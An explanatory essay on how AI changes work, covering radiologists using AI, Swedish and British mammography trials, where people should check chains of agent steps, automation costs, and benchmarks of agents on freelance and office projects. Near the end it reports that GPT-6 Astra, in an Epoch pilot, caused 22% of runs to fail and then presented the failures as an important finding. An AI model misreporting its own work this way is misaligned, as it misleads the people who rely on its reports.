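The researchers traced the problem to two errors in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. A simple version of their model is:

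odds of disease = prior odds × own evidence × (AI's evidence)ʷ

Here w is the weight the radiologist gives the AI. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist finds no evidence either way, but the AI detects a pattern that multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The odds should rise to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. If w is one half, they rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%. Radiologists in the experiment gave the AI too little weight.

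The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and the radiologist and the AI both react to the same shadow, which triples the odds. The correct probability is then 25%, because the shadow is only one piece of evidence. A radiologist who counts it twice arrives at 50%.

Because of these errors, assigning each case to either the AI or the radiologist can work better than showing the radiologist the AI's answer. In an example with invented figures but the same pattern as the experiment, the AI's confidence is high in 60 of 100 cases and low in the other 40.

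| Who decides | Correct when AI is confident (of 60) | Correct when AI is unsure (of 40) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| AI alone | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's answer | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| AI if confident, otherwise radiologist alone | 57 | 32 | 89 |

Radiologists sometimes overrule the AI when it is confident and correct, and its predictions distract them when it is unsure. Dividing the cases between the AI and a radiologist avoids both problems and saves time, since the radiologist reads only 40 of them. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, having them read cases with AI assistance is rarely the best arrangement.

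Radiologists can also trust a computer too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2004 experiment that Works in Progress describes, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with prompts from computer-aided detection software, and a second group read the same films without prompts. The readers with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those without found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had failed to mark, which suggests that readers took the absence of a prompt to mean the film was clear. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

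The software in that experiment was far less accurate than current AI. The 2023 experiment also used an older system and took place outside ordinary clinical work. Neither result rules out a better way of combining people and AI, and researchers in Sweden have since tested one on a much larger scale.

### Sweden's trial of one reading instead of two

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women screened at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022 to either the usual double reading or reading with AI support.

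*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to wait until the end of their reading to turn on the marks showing where the AI had found something suspicious.

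The table combines these results with the final ones from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years of the last.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
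| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The AI made the second reading unnecessary for about 92% of the women. Radiologists still did the first reading, held just as many consensus meetings and decided whom to recall. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1% of examinations, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

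The final results are good, but less striking than the 29% suggests. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

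Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found between screenings. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number found between screenings should have fallen by much more. So some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. But the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and Gommers and colleagues report that fewer large and aggressive cancers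 were found between screenings with AI. Later screening rounds should show how many of the early finds benefited the women.

The trial doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. The AI sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas, so radiologists may have found more cancers because of the marks, because they knew the risk score, or both. The 16 radiologists were mostly experienced, and the trial used one AI product and one make of scanner. It counted readings rather than hours and did not record how the radiologists used the time they saved. Hernström and colleagues suggest that they could spend it on more complex work with patients.

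### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In MASAI a radiologist still looked at every image. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara calls this the first such approval for breast AI anywhere. The certificate, a CE mark under the EU's rules for medical devices, covers only organised screening examinations that the software classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining examinations.

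About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to Vara, so the software could in principle take over most of the reading. A monitoring system checks the software at each site, including for changes in the scanners and in recall and cancer detection rates. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. Vara does not expect screening programmes to switch immediately, because national guidelines must allow it first.

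The published evidence for letting AI clear mammograms alone is weaker than Vara's announcement implies. Vara points to PRAIM, a German study published in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, and radiologists chose when to use the AI. Vara has also not named the body that assessed the software.

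*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers applied a commercial AI to 30,724 past examinations. Using it to select images for radiologists could have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. With two readings per examination, a cut of more than half means that some images have no human reader. In a programme that screens 100,000 women and finds 600 cancers, this would save 140,000 of 200,000 readings and miss about 16 of those cancers. The AI might also find cancers that radiologists had overlooked, so the net effect could differ from a loss of 16.

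Britain is testing a more cautious change. In November 2026 the National Health Service launched EDITH, a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres and assigns each clinic day at random to one of three procedures:

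- Two people read every mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it and AI acts as the second reader.
- AI estimates the risk first, then one person reads low-risk images and two read high-risk ones, much as in MASAI.

At least one person reads every image in all three procedures, so EDITH will not test the unsupervised reading that Vara's certificate allows. If the readers disagree, or if the AI in the third procedure finds a very high risk, one or more other experts decide. The researchers will look for an increase of at least one detected cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000.

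A study of 115,973 past NHS scans gives some reason to expect AI to do well as a second reader. Imperial College London reports that AI in that role detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. Unlike a study of past scans, the EDITH trial can show how radiologists respond when the AI disagrees with them. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

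### How far the case supports "tasks, not jobs"

Radiology's last ten years support the claim that automating a task is different from automating a job, at least for radiologists in American hospitals. They do many things besides reading scans, and the number of scans has kept rising. It is less certain that they have moved to other tasks as AI improved. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors spend more time on the rest of their work, but the time-use study dates from 2012, before hospitals had modern AI. To test Herpfer's claim, researchers would have to repeat that study in hospitals that rely on AI and in similar ones that don't.

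The case is weaker for people who mainly read screening images. Double reading takes about 2,000 readings per 1,000 women. MASAI's procedure took 1,155, including consensus meetings, and a 70% cut like the one in the Norwegian study would leave 600. Cheaper reading does not by itself bring in more women, because health authorities decide whom to invite and how often. They could expand screening, and recent guidelines recommend it for more age groups, but they would have to screen many more women to make up for the drop in readings.

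Many European countries have too few breast radiologists, so AI may at first shorten queues and reduce vacancies. Once a programme has filled its vacancies, having radiologists read fewer mammograms would reduce the number it needs, unless they take on other work, such as examining recalled women and performing biopsies. A screening programme that plans to use AI could start training its readers for that work now. It also has to decide who is liable when software clears a mammogram that shows cancer. If the manufacturer accepts liability, as the maker of IDx-DR did for its own product, the programme has one less reason to keep a radiologist reading normal images.

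## Where a person should check a chain of AI steps

A firm that uses an AI agent has to decide which steps of a task a person checks, much as a breast-screening programme that uses AI has to decide which mammograms a radiologist still reads. The wholesaler's agent may need a dozen steps to settle one disputed invoice, and the clerk could check after every step, after some steps, or only at the end. Frequent checks use up the time the agent was supposed to save, but with few checks an early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

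*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models this choice. Work consists of steps in a fixed order, and the firm chooses one of three modes for each step:

- Manual: a person does the step.
- Augmented: AI does the step and a person checks the output.
- Automated: AI does the step and passes the output straight to the next AI step.

An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one, so a person checks only the last output.

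### The cost of a chain

If the output fails the check, the AI starts the chain again and keeps trying until it succeeds. The person's expected time is

time for a chain = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check the last output once, and each q is the probability that the AI succeeds at one step. If t is 4 minutes and the AI succeeds at each of two steps 90% of the time, the chain takes an average of 4 / 0.81, or about 4.9 minutes. Adding a step does not lengthen the check, but it lowers the chance that the last output passes. The model counts only human time, as if the firm paid a flat subscription for the AI.

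The paper gives an example with three steps. Suppose the clerk has to collect the records on a disputed invoice, find the cause of the discrepancy and write to the supplier. The numbers come from the paper and are treated here as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check | AI succeeds | AI with a check after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Finding the cause | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
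| Writing the letter | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, only the letter is worth giving to the AI. The clerk would collect the records and find the cause by hand, and the whole job would take 35.4 minutes. But if the AI does all three steps and the clerk checks only the letter, the job takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI needs almost four attempts on average, mostly because it often fails to find the cause. The chain is still faster because the clerk never has to check the records, which would take as long as collecting them.

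The AI does a step that the clerk does better, because that step lies between two others worth giving to the AI. An exposure score calculated separately for each step would not reflect this.

The example is less clear about where the check should go. If the clerk checks the AI's work after it finds the cause and again after it writes the letter, the job takes 16.7 minutes, only 1.1 minutes more than with one check. The paper assumes that checking the letter takes 4 minutes however many unchecked steps came before it. If a single check at the end took more than about 4.3 minutes, because the clerk also had to look into the cause, two checks would be faster. If it took more than about 9.1 minutes, the clerk would do better to collect the records and find the cause by hand. The paper acknowledges that longer chains could take longer to check, but says chaining still saves time if the extra checking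 takes less time than the added step would on its own.

### Why the order of steps matters

A second example has two steps that are fairly easy for the AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time. If a person checks every step, an easy step would take 8.6 minutes with AI and a hard one 11.7, so AI is not worth using for any single step.

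If easy and hard steps alternate, chains don't help either, and the clerk does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the same steps are reordered so that the two easy ones are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check. Those two steps then take 6 / 0.49, or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16, and the total falls to about 24.2 minutes.

The February version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's background research, slides and examples are all preparation, so AI can do them in one chain. A tutor does similar work between questions to the student, which breaks up the chain. Firms can't always reorder steps. For example, the clerk can't write to the supplier before knowing what went wrong. But firms can often group steps. If the clerk makes all the phone calls in the morning, the agent can then do the paperwork without interruption.

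For workflows in which every check takes the same time, the paper derives a simple rule that comes close to the best plan. The firm keeps adding steps to a chain until one more would make the chain's overall chance of success too low, and has a person check the work there. If the AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the formula shows that a chain of about 20 steps needs the least checking time per step, even though such a chain fails almost two times in three. This result assumes that checks catch every failure and that a failure only wastes time.

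Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. The paper considers the last two steps of the disputed invoice as the AI gradually improves.

| AI succeeds at the letter | AI succeeds at the cause | Fastest plan | Clerk's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | almost never | Both by hand | 14.0 |
| 60% | 0.4% | AI writes the letter | 12.7 |
| 80% | 9% | AI writes the letter | 11.0 |
| 90% | 31% | AI writes the letter | 10.4 |
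| 95% | 57% | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 |
| 99% | 90% | AI does both in a chain | 4.5 |

Going from 80% to 90% on the letter saves about half a minute, while going from 90% to 95% saves three minutes because the chain becomes worthwhile.

### Evidence from how people use AI

The paper tests these ideas on two sets of workflows. In one, each occupation in O∗NET is a workflow and its tasks are the steps. The other consists of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, that working groups at the American Productivity & Quality Center documented step by step. To see where people use AI, the researchers matched both sets to Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude. By this measure, people used AI for 13% of the O∗NET tasks and 4% of the documented steps.

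| Prediction | O∗NET occupations | Documented processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps cluster together | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 by chance |
| AI use is more likely next to another AI step | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely | Too few comparable steps to test |
| Scattered exposure means less AI use | No detectable effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use for each standard deviation of scatter |

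The evidence for neighbouring steps is the most persuasive, because it comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations. Without controls for the type of occupation or task, the effect was about 11 points, but roughly half of that reflected differences between kinds of work. With those controls, AI use two steps away made no clear difference.

The evidence on scattered exposure is weaker. The February version reported that scattered exposure substantially lowered AI use across occupations, but the October version no longer finds this. The effect is larger in the documented processes, but the researchers could confidently match only 15% of the steps to an O∗NET task, and the size of the effect varies a good deal with how strictly they match them.

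O∗NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in order. To test this, they gave it shuffled steps from 345 documented processes. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the documented order, compared with 50% by chance, and reproduced the whole sequence 24% of the time. It also ordered 79% of pairs correctly in records of how organisations had handled fines, loans, hospital care and travel claims. Some mistakes came from ambiguous labels. In one log, it placed "Request Payment" at the start, treating it as an employee's claim, when it was the finance system's request near the end.

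Even with better ordering, the data would not show whether two neighbouring tasks that both appear in Claude conversations formed a chain, because a person may have checked the first before starting the second. Among tasks that people mostly delegated to Claude, the effect of neighbours was smaller and often not statistically significant. The results are also correlations from chat conversations, so they support the idea that neighbouring steps matter but provide little evidence about how far apart a firm should place the checks on an agent.

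### When the check misses errors

The formula for a chain assumes that the person catches every failure. The following calculation drops that assumption and is not in the paper. Suppose a chain succeeds with probability q, and the checker accepts all good work and catches a share c of the failures. The checker then accepts a share q of all attempts because they are good, and a share (1 − q)(1 − c) by mistake. The bad share of accepted work is

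bad share = (1 − q)(1 − c) / [q + (1 − q)(1 − c)]

If the checker catches 90% of failures and the chain succeeds 90% of the time, about 1.1% of accepted work is bad. In the disputed-invoice example, the chain succeeds only 25.65% of the time, so with the same catch rate, 22.5% of the accepted letters would be wrong. To reduce that to 1%, the clerk would have to catch about 99.7% of the failures.

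Missed errors also make a chain look faster than it is. The clerk stops at the first output that seems right, so the average time falls from 15.6 minutes to 12.1, which a firm that measured only time would count as an improvement.

An additional check can help a great deal. Suppose the clerk checks the cause before the AI writes the letter, then checks the cause and the letter together at the end, and restarts the job if the final check fails. If the final check still takes 4 minutes and each check independently catches 90% of failures, the result is:

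| Checks | Clerk's minutes | Bad share of accepted letters |
|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 12.1 | 22.5% |
| After finding the cause, and at the end | 18.5 | 3.8% |

The second arrangement takes about 50% longer than the first, but it is still much faster than the 35.4 minutes without a chain, and it cuts the share of bad letters by more than four-fifths. The benefit depends on the final check catching mistakes that the clerk missed earlier. If the clerk accepts a wrong explanation and never questions it again, about 21% of the accepted letters are still wrong. Having a different person do the final check, or giving the clerk evidence that the AI did not select, might make the two checks more independent.

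### Errors with a common cause

The model also assumes that failures are independent between steps and between attempts. In practice they often have a common cause, such as a badly scanned invoice, so a chain can perform better or worse than the formula suggests.

A chain can succeed more often when failures at different steps within one attempt have a common cause. In the four-step example, the AI succeeds at each easy step 70% of the time, so a chain of both easy steps succeeds 49% of the time if failures are independent. If the AI fails at both steps on the same invoices, the chain succeeds 70% of the time and takes 8.6 minutes instead of 12.2.

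Retrying doesn't help when the same cause makes every attempt fail. Suppose the AI settles 25.65% of disputed invoices correctly and fails on the rest no matter how many times it tries. If the clerk gives up after one failed attempt and does the job by hand, which takes 39 minutes, the average time per invoice is 33 minutes. If the clerk gives up only after three failures, the average is 38.9 minutes, so the AI saves almost no time. Before relying on retries, a firm should run the agent several times on the same difficult cases to see whether the result changes.

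The AI's errors can also be the ones that are hardest for people to see. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 are good, 40 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. The clerk catches every obvious error but only 40% of the subtle ones, and so accepts 6 bad outputs along with the 50 good ones, a bad share of 10.7%. A better model then makes only 10 obvious errors but still makes 10 subtle ones, and the bad share falls to 7.0%. A firm that assumed the clerk still caught 88% of all errors, as before, would expect 2.9%. The firm therefore has to remeasure the share of errors its checkers catch whenever it changes the model, for instance by adding known mistakes to the work.

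### Errors that no one can undo

In the model, the only loss from a failed attempt is the time spent checking it. This assumption is reasonable for a draft, which the clerk can discard, but not for a payment or an email that the agent has already sent. In the disputed-invoice example, the AI fails 2.9 times for every success. If it sent each letter before the clerk checked it, the supplier would receive about three wrong letters before the right one.

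A human check therefore belongs before any step that the firm can't easily undo, provided the possible loss justifies it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 2% of payments wrong, and the clerk can catch 90% of these mistakes with a two-minute check, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. The check is worthwhile if

0.02 × 0.9 × cost of a wrong payment > $1

so the clerk should check payments for which a mistake would cost more than about $56. The relevant cost is what the firm would lose, which may be much less than the amount of the payment if the supplier is likely to return the money. The firm could also make the step reversible, for example by holding payments for a day, and then check a whole batch at once.

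### Redrawing jobs around the chain

So far, the same clerk does or checks every step. In the long run, a firm can also move steps between jobs. It again has to weigh paying skilled workers for simple work against the cost of coordination. The paper assumes a worker's wage is proportional to the total skill the job requires, whichever task the worker is doing.

When work passes from one job to another, the first worker spends extra time on the handoff. The cost of a job is

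wage bill = total skill × (working time + handoff time)

In the paper's example, three tasks require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours (the paper doesn't specify the unit). A handoff after task A takes 3 hours, and one after task B takes half an hour.

| Jobs | Cost without handoffs | Cost with handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 9 | 18.5 |
| A and B together, C separate | 16 | 18 |
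| A separate, B and C together | 15 | 24 |
| All in one job | 30 | 30 |

The firm puts tasks A and B in the same job to avoid the three-hour handoff between them. If handoffs took no time, it would give each task to a specialist.

Changing the numbers in the example shows that AI can make jobs narrower or broader. If AI does task A and checking it requires a skill of only 1, the handoff after A costs less because the person doing it earns less. Three separate jobs then cost 10.5, compared with 11 for the old arrangement, so the firm splits A from B. If AI instead reduces task C to a quarter-hour check that requires a skill of only 0.25, one person can do everything for 13.8, compared with 14.1 for the old arrangement, so the firm combines all the tasks into one job.

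The effect therefore depends on which task AI takes over and how much skill it takes to check the result. The paper did not test this part of the model, because firms have had too little time to reorganise. The model also assumes that skills simply add up. If someone who can do task A already knows most of what task B requires, a broad job costs less than the table shows.

### Whether partial automation is the cheapest outcome

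A firm could also reduce checking by paying for more accurate AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often isn't worth it. Each increase in data, training or model size improves an AI system by less than the one before, so the last gains in accuracy cost the most. A firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the rest of the task to people. The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

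One way to estimate how much labour a given accuracy saves is to measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a worker has to sort objects into eight equally likely categories, which is like answering three yes-or-no questions. If the AI narrows the choice to two categories, the worker has one question left and the AI has saved two-thirds of the work. The method draws on psychological experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty.

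Li and colleagues then trained an image-recognition model in 80 different set-ups. According to the curve they fitted to the results, using 100 times as much training computation and four times as much data raises the labour saved from 80% to 91% when there are two possible answers, and from 35% to 75% when there are 500.

They applied this to 420 visual tasks in the American economy and surveyed workers to find out how accurately each task needs to be done. The table shows how much of the work that computer vision could technically do is worth automating, measured by pay.

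| Who shares the AI system | Partial automation | Full automation | Not worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the automation is partial when each firm has to build its own system, as the argument predicts, but nearly all of it is full when everyone shares one. Sharing matters so much because, in the model, engineering each system costs about $3.5 million over five years, which few firms could recover from one visual task. Even with a shared system, the work amounts to less than 4% of all US pay, because most jobs involve little of this kind of visual work.

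The shared case may be closer to how firms now get AI. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already charge per use for their language models, although they thought industry-specific services were generally not yet available. A firm that rents a general agent doesn't pay to train it, but must still connect the agent to its own records and procedures.

Falling AI prices have a similar effect to sharing. In this example with invented figures, a task costs $1 million when people do it. AI costs $100,000 if it saves 80% of the labour, $400,000 if it saves 95% and $2 million if it saves all of it. The table shows the total cost of labour and AI.

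| Labour saved | AI at full price | AI at a fifth of the price | AI at a fiftieth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 80% | $300,000 | $220,000 | $202,000 |
| 95% | $450,000 | $130,000 | $58,000 |
| 100% | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |

In every column, the last 5% of accuracy costs four times as much as everything before it, but the cheapest choice still moves from 80% to 95% and then to full automation. So the rising cost of accuracy is not enough to make partial automation permanent. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.22 a year, so a fiftyfold drop would take about 20 years. If the price of a given accuracy fell tenfold a year, the same drop would take less than two years. They also hold engineering costs fixed, but these could fall if AI agents did much of the engineering.

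Some tasks would stay partly automated for longer. The estimates suggest that if each industry used one system, AI would fully automate nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who choose among a few categories. It would only assist zoologists who identify animals, who choose among about 260. Partial automation can still leave little work for people. Where it was the cheapest choice for an industry, AI did an average of 93% of the visual work.

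The model may also overstate how much partial automation saves, because it assumes that a person can start where the AI stopped. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists took longer when they saw the AI's predictions. If people have to examine the whole case again, a firm may do better to automate a task completely or not at all.

Other reasons for keeping a person involved do not depend on the price of AI. Someone may have to take legal responsibility for the result, or a mistake may cost more than a check. Only greater accuracy would reduce the need to check for costly mistakes. If the wholesaler's agent got 0.2% of payments wrong instead of 2%, and the clerk still caught 90% of the mistakes, the clerk would need to check only payments where a mistake would cost more than about $556.

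## How much of a whole job AI agents can complete

An agent that settles a disputed invoice correctly may still be unable to close a wholesaler's monthly accounts, let alone do a clerk's whole job. Complete pieces of work include steps that tests of single tasks usually leave out. In one real freelance project, a client supplied a dozen files for a bathroom redesign, including a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements. The client expected a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of the new room. Whoever does this project has to find the requirements in the files, reconcile the photos with the measurements, make every drawing follow the brief, and judge when the result is good enough to send.

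An agent can do most of a project well and still fail, because a client may reject the whole project over one wrong part, as in O-ring production. If a project has ten independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 70% of the time will meet all ten in about 3% of projects, rising to about 35% if it meets each one 90% of the time. The share of projects that agents complete successfully can therefore stay near zero while they improve at every part of the work, and then rise quickly.

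### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects like the bathroom design. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, who had already done the work for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the longest took over 100. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

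Each project consists of the brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then independently compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work passes.

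Manus, the best agent at launch, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These projects were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value. The researchers sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem, and one piece of work could have several.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete or malformed work | 35.7% |
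| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Files inconsistent with one another | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In another project, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. These are mostly failures to put the parts of a project together and check them. Mazeika and colleagues trace many such failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking requires looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. Agents did best on projects that needed little such checking, such as sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

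### Scores since the launch

Scores have risen fast. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
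| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score on 240 projects rose from 6 successes to 38 and then to about 99. The rise up to July came partly from better models, but the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to act as a critic. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and kept sending the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. This helped because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it.

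A critic agent can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human pass rate on earlier models. On GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of the work, while people passed 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of what the judge accepted. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had made its attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work the agents were bad at. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether to send their work to a client.

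A firm would also find it harder to check an agent's work than the evaluators did. The evaluators took an average of 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the agent's work with the freelancer's finished work. A firm that gives a project to an agent instead of a freelancer doesn't have that finished work to compare with.

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), more than the freelancers' average price. With the same spending and a success rate of 41.3%, each accepted project would cost about $360, although a person would still have to find and redo the failed projects. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that running Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting on a coding test raised the average cost to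 $44.70 per task but gave a lower score than a cheaper setting.

The July models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken a person longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but could not reliably transcribe music or test a game by playing it. A firm that gives an agent all the short jobs and keeps the long ones for its staff may therefore be dividing the work badly.

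### What self-contained briefs leave out

When the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, AI models were already doing well on individual professional tasks. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the work activities in 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. In October 2025, the best models' output was approaching the experts' in quality.

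The two tests cover different kinds of work, so the gap between their scores doesn't accurately measure how much harder complete projects are. The freelance projects involve far more design, video and audio, and they take longer. But GDPval also gives the model much of the information a worker would have to find. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did better when given more context for a task. In an office, somebody has to know which context is relevant and where to find it.

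Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly criticize both tests for using well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers supplied the brief and files with their finished work, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. The agent never has to discover that the client wants something other than what the brief describes.

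The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. Its 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Some exclusions could make agents look worse than they are, such as back-end programming, which the researchers left out because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. But most of the exclusions that matter for permanent jobs could make agents look better than they are. A freelancer's work ends when the files are delivered, while the wholesaler's clerk deals with the same suppliers every month, remembers which of them round up their invoices, and has to answer for last year's accounts. The clerk may also have authority to accept a late delivery or refuse a payment. Even if an agent passed every project in the index, that would not show whether it can be trusted with such decisions. Mollick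 (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, came closer to testing a real job by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees.

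*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which an editor who read only the write-up might have believed.

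*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. The test covered only 11 tasks, and Epoch is a single small organisation with demanding standards, but the results suggest that an agent can pass many freelance projects and still need someone to correct its work in an ordinary office job.

### What people still do inside AI companies

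AI companies use agents more heavily than most other firms, so their staff's work is an early sign of which tasks remain. In a securities filing, which Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed how much of its code Claude writes. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) includes Google DeepMind's figure.

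| Company | What it measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code contributions that Claude wrote, September 2026 | over 90% |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision, August 2026 | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute, October 2026 | about 88% |

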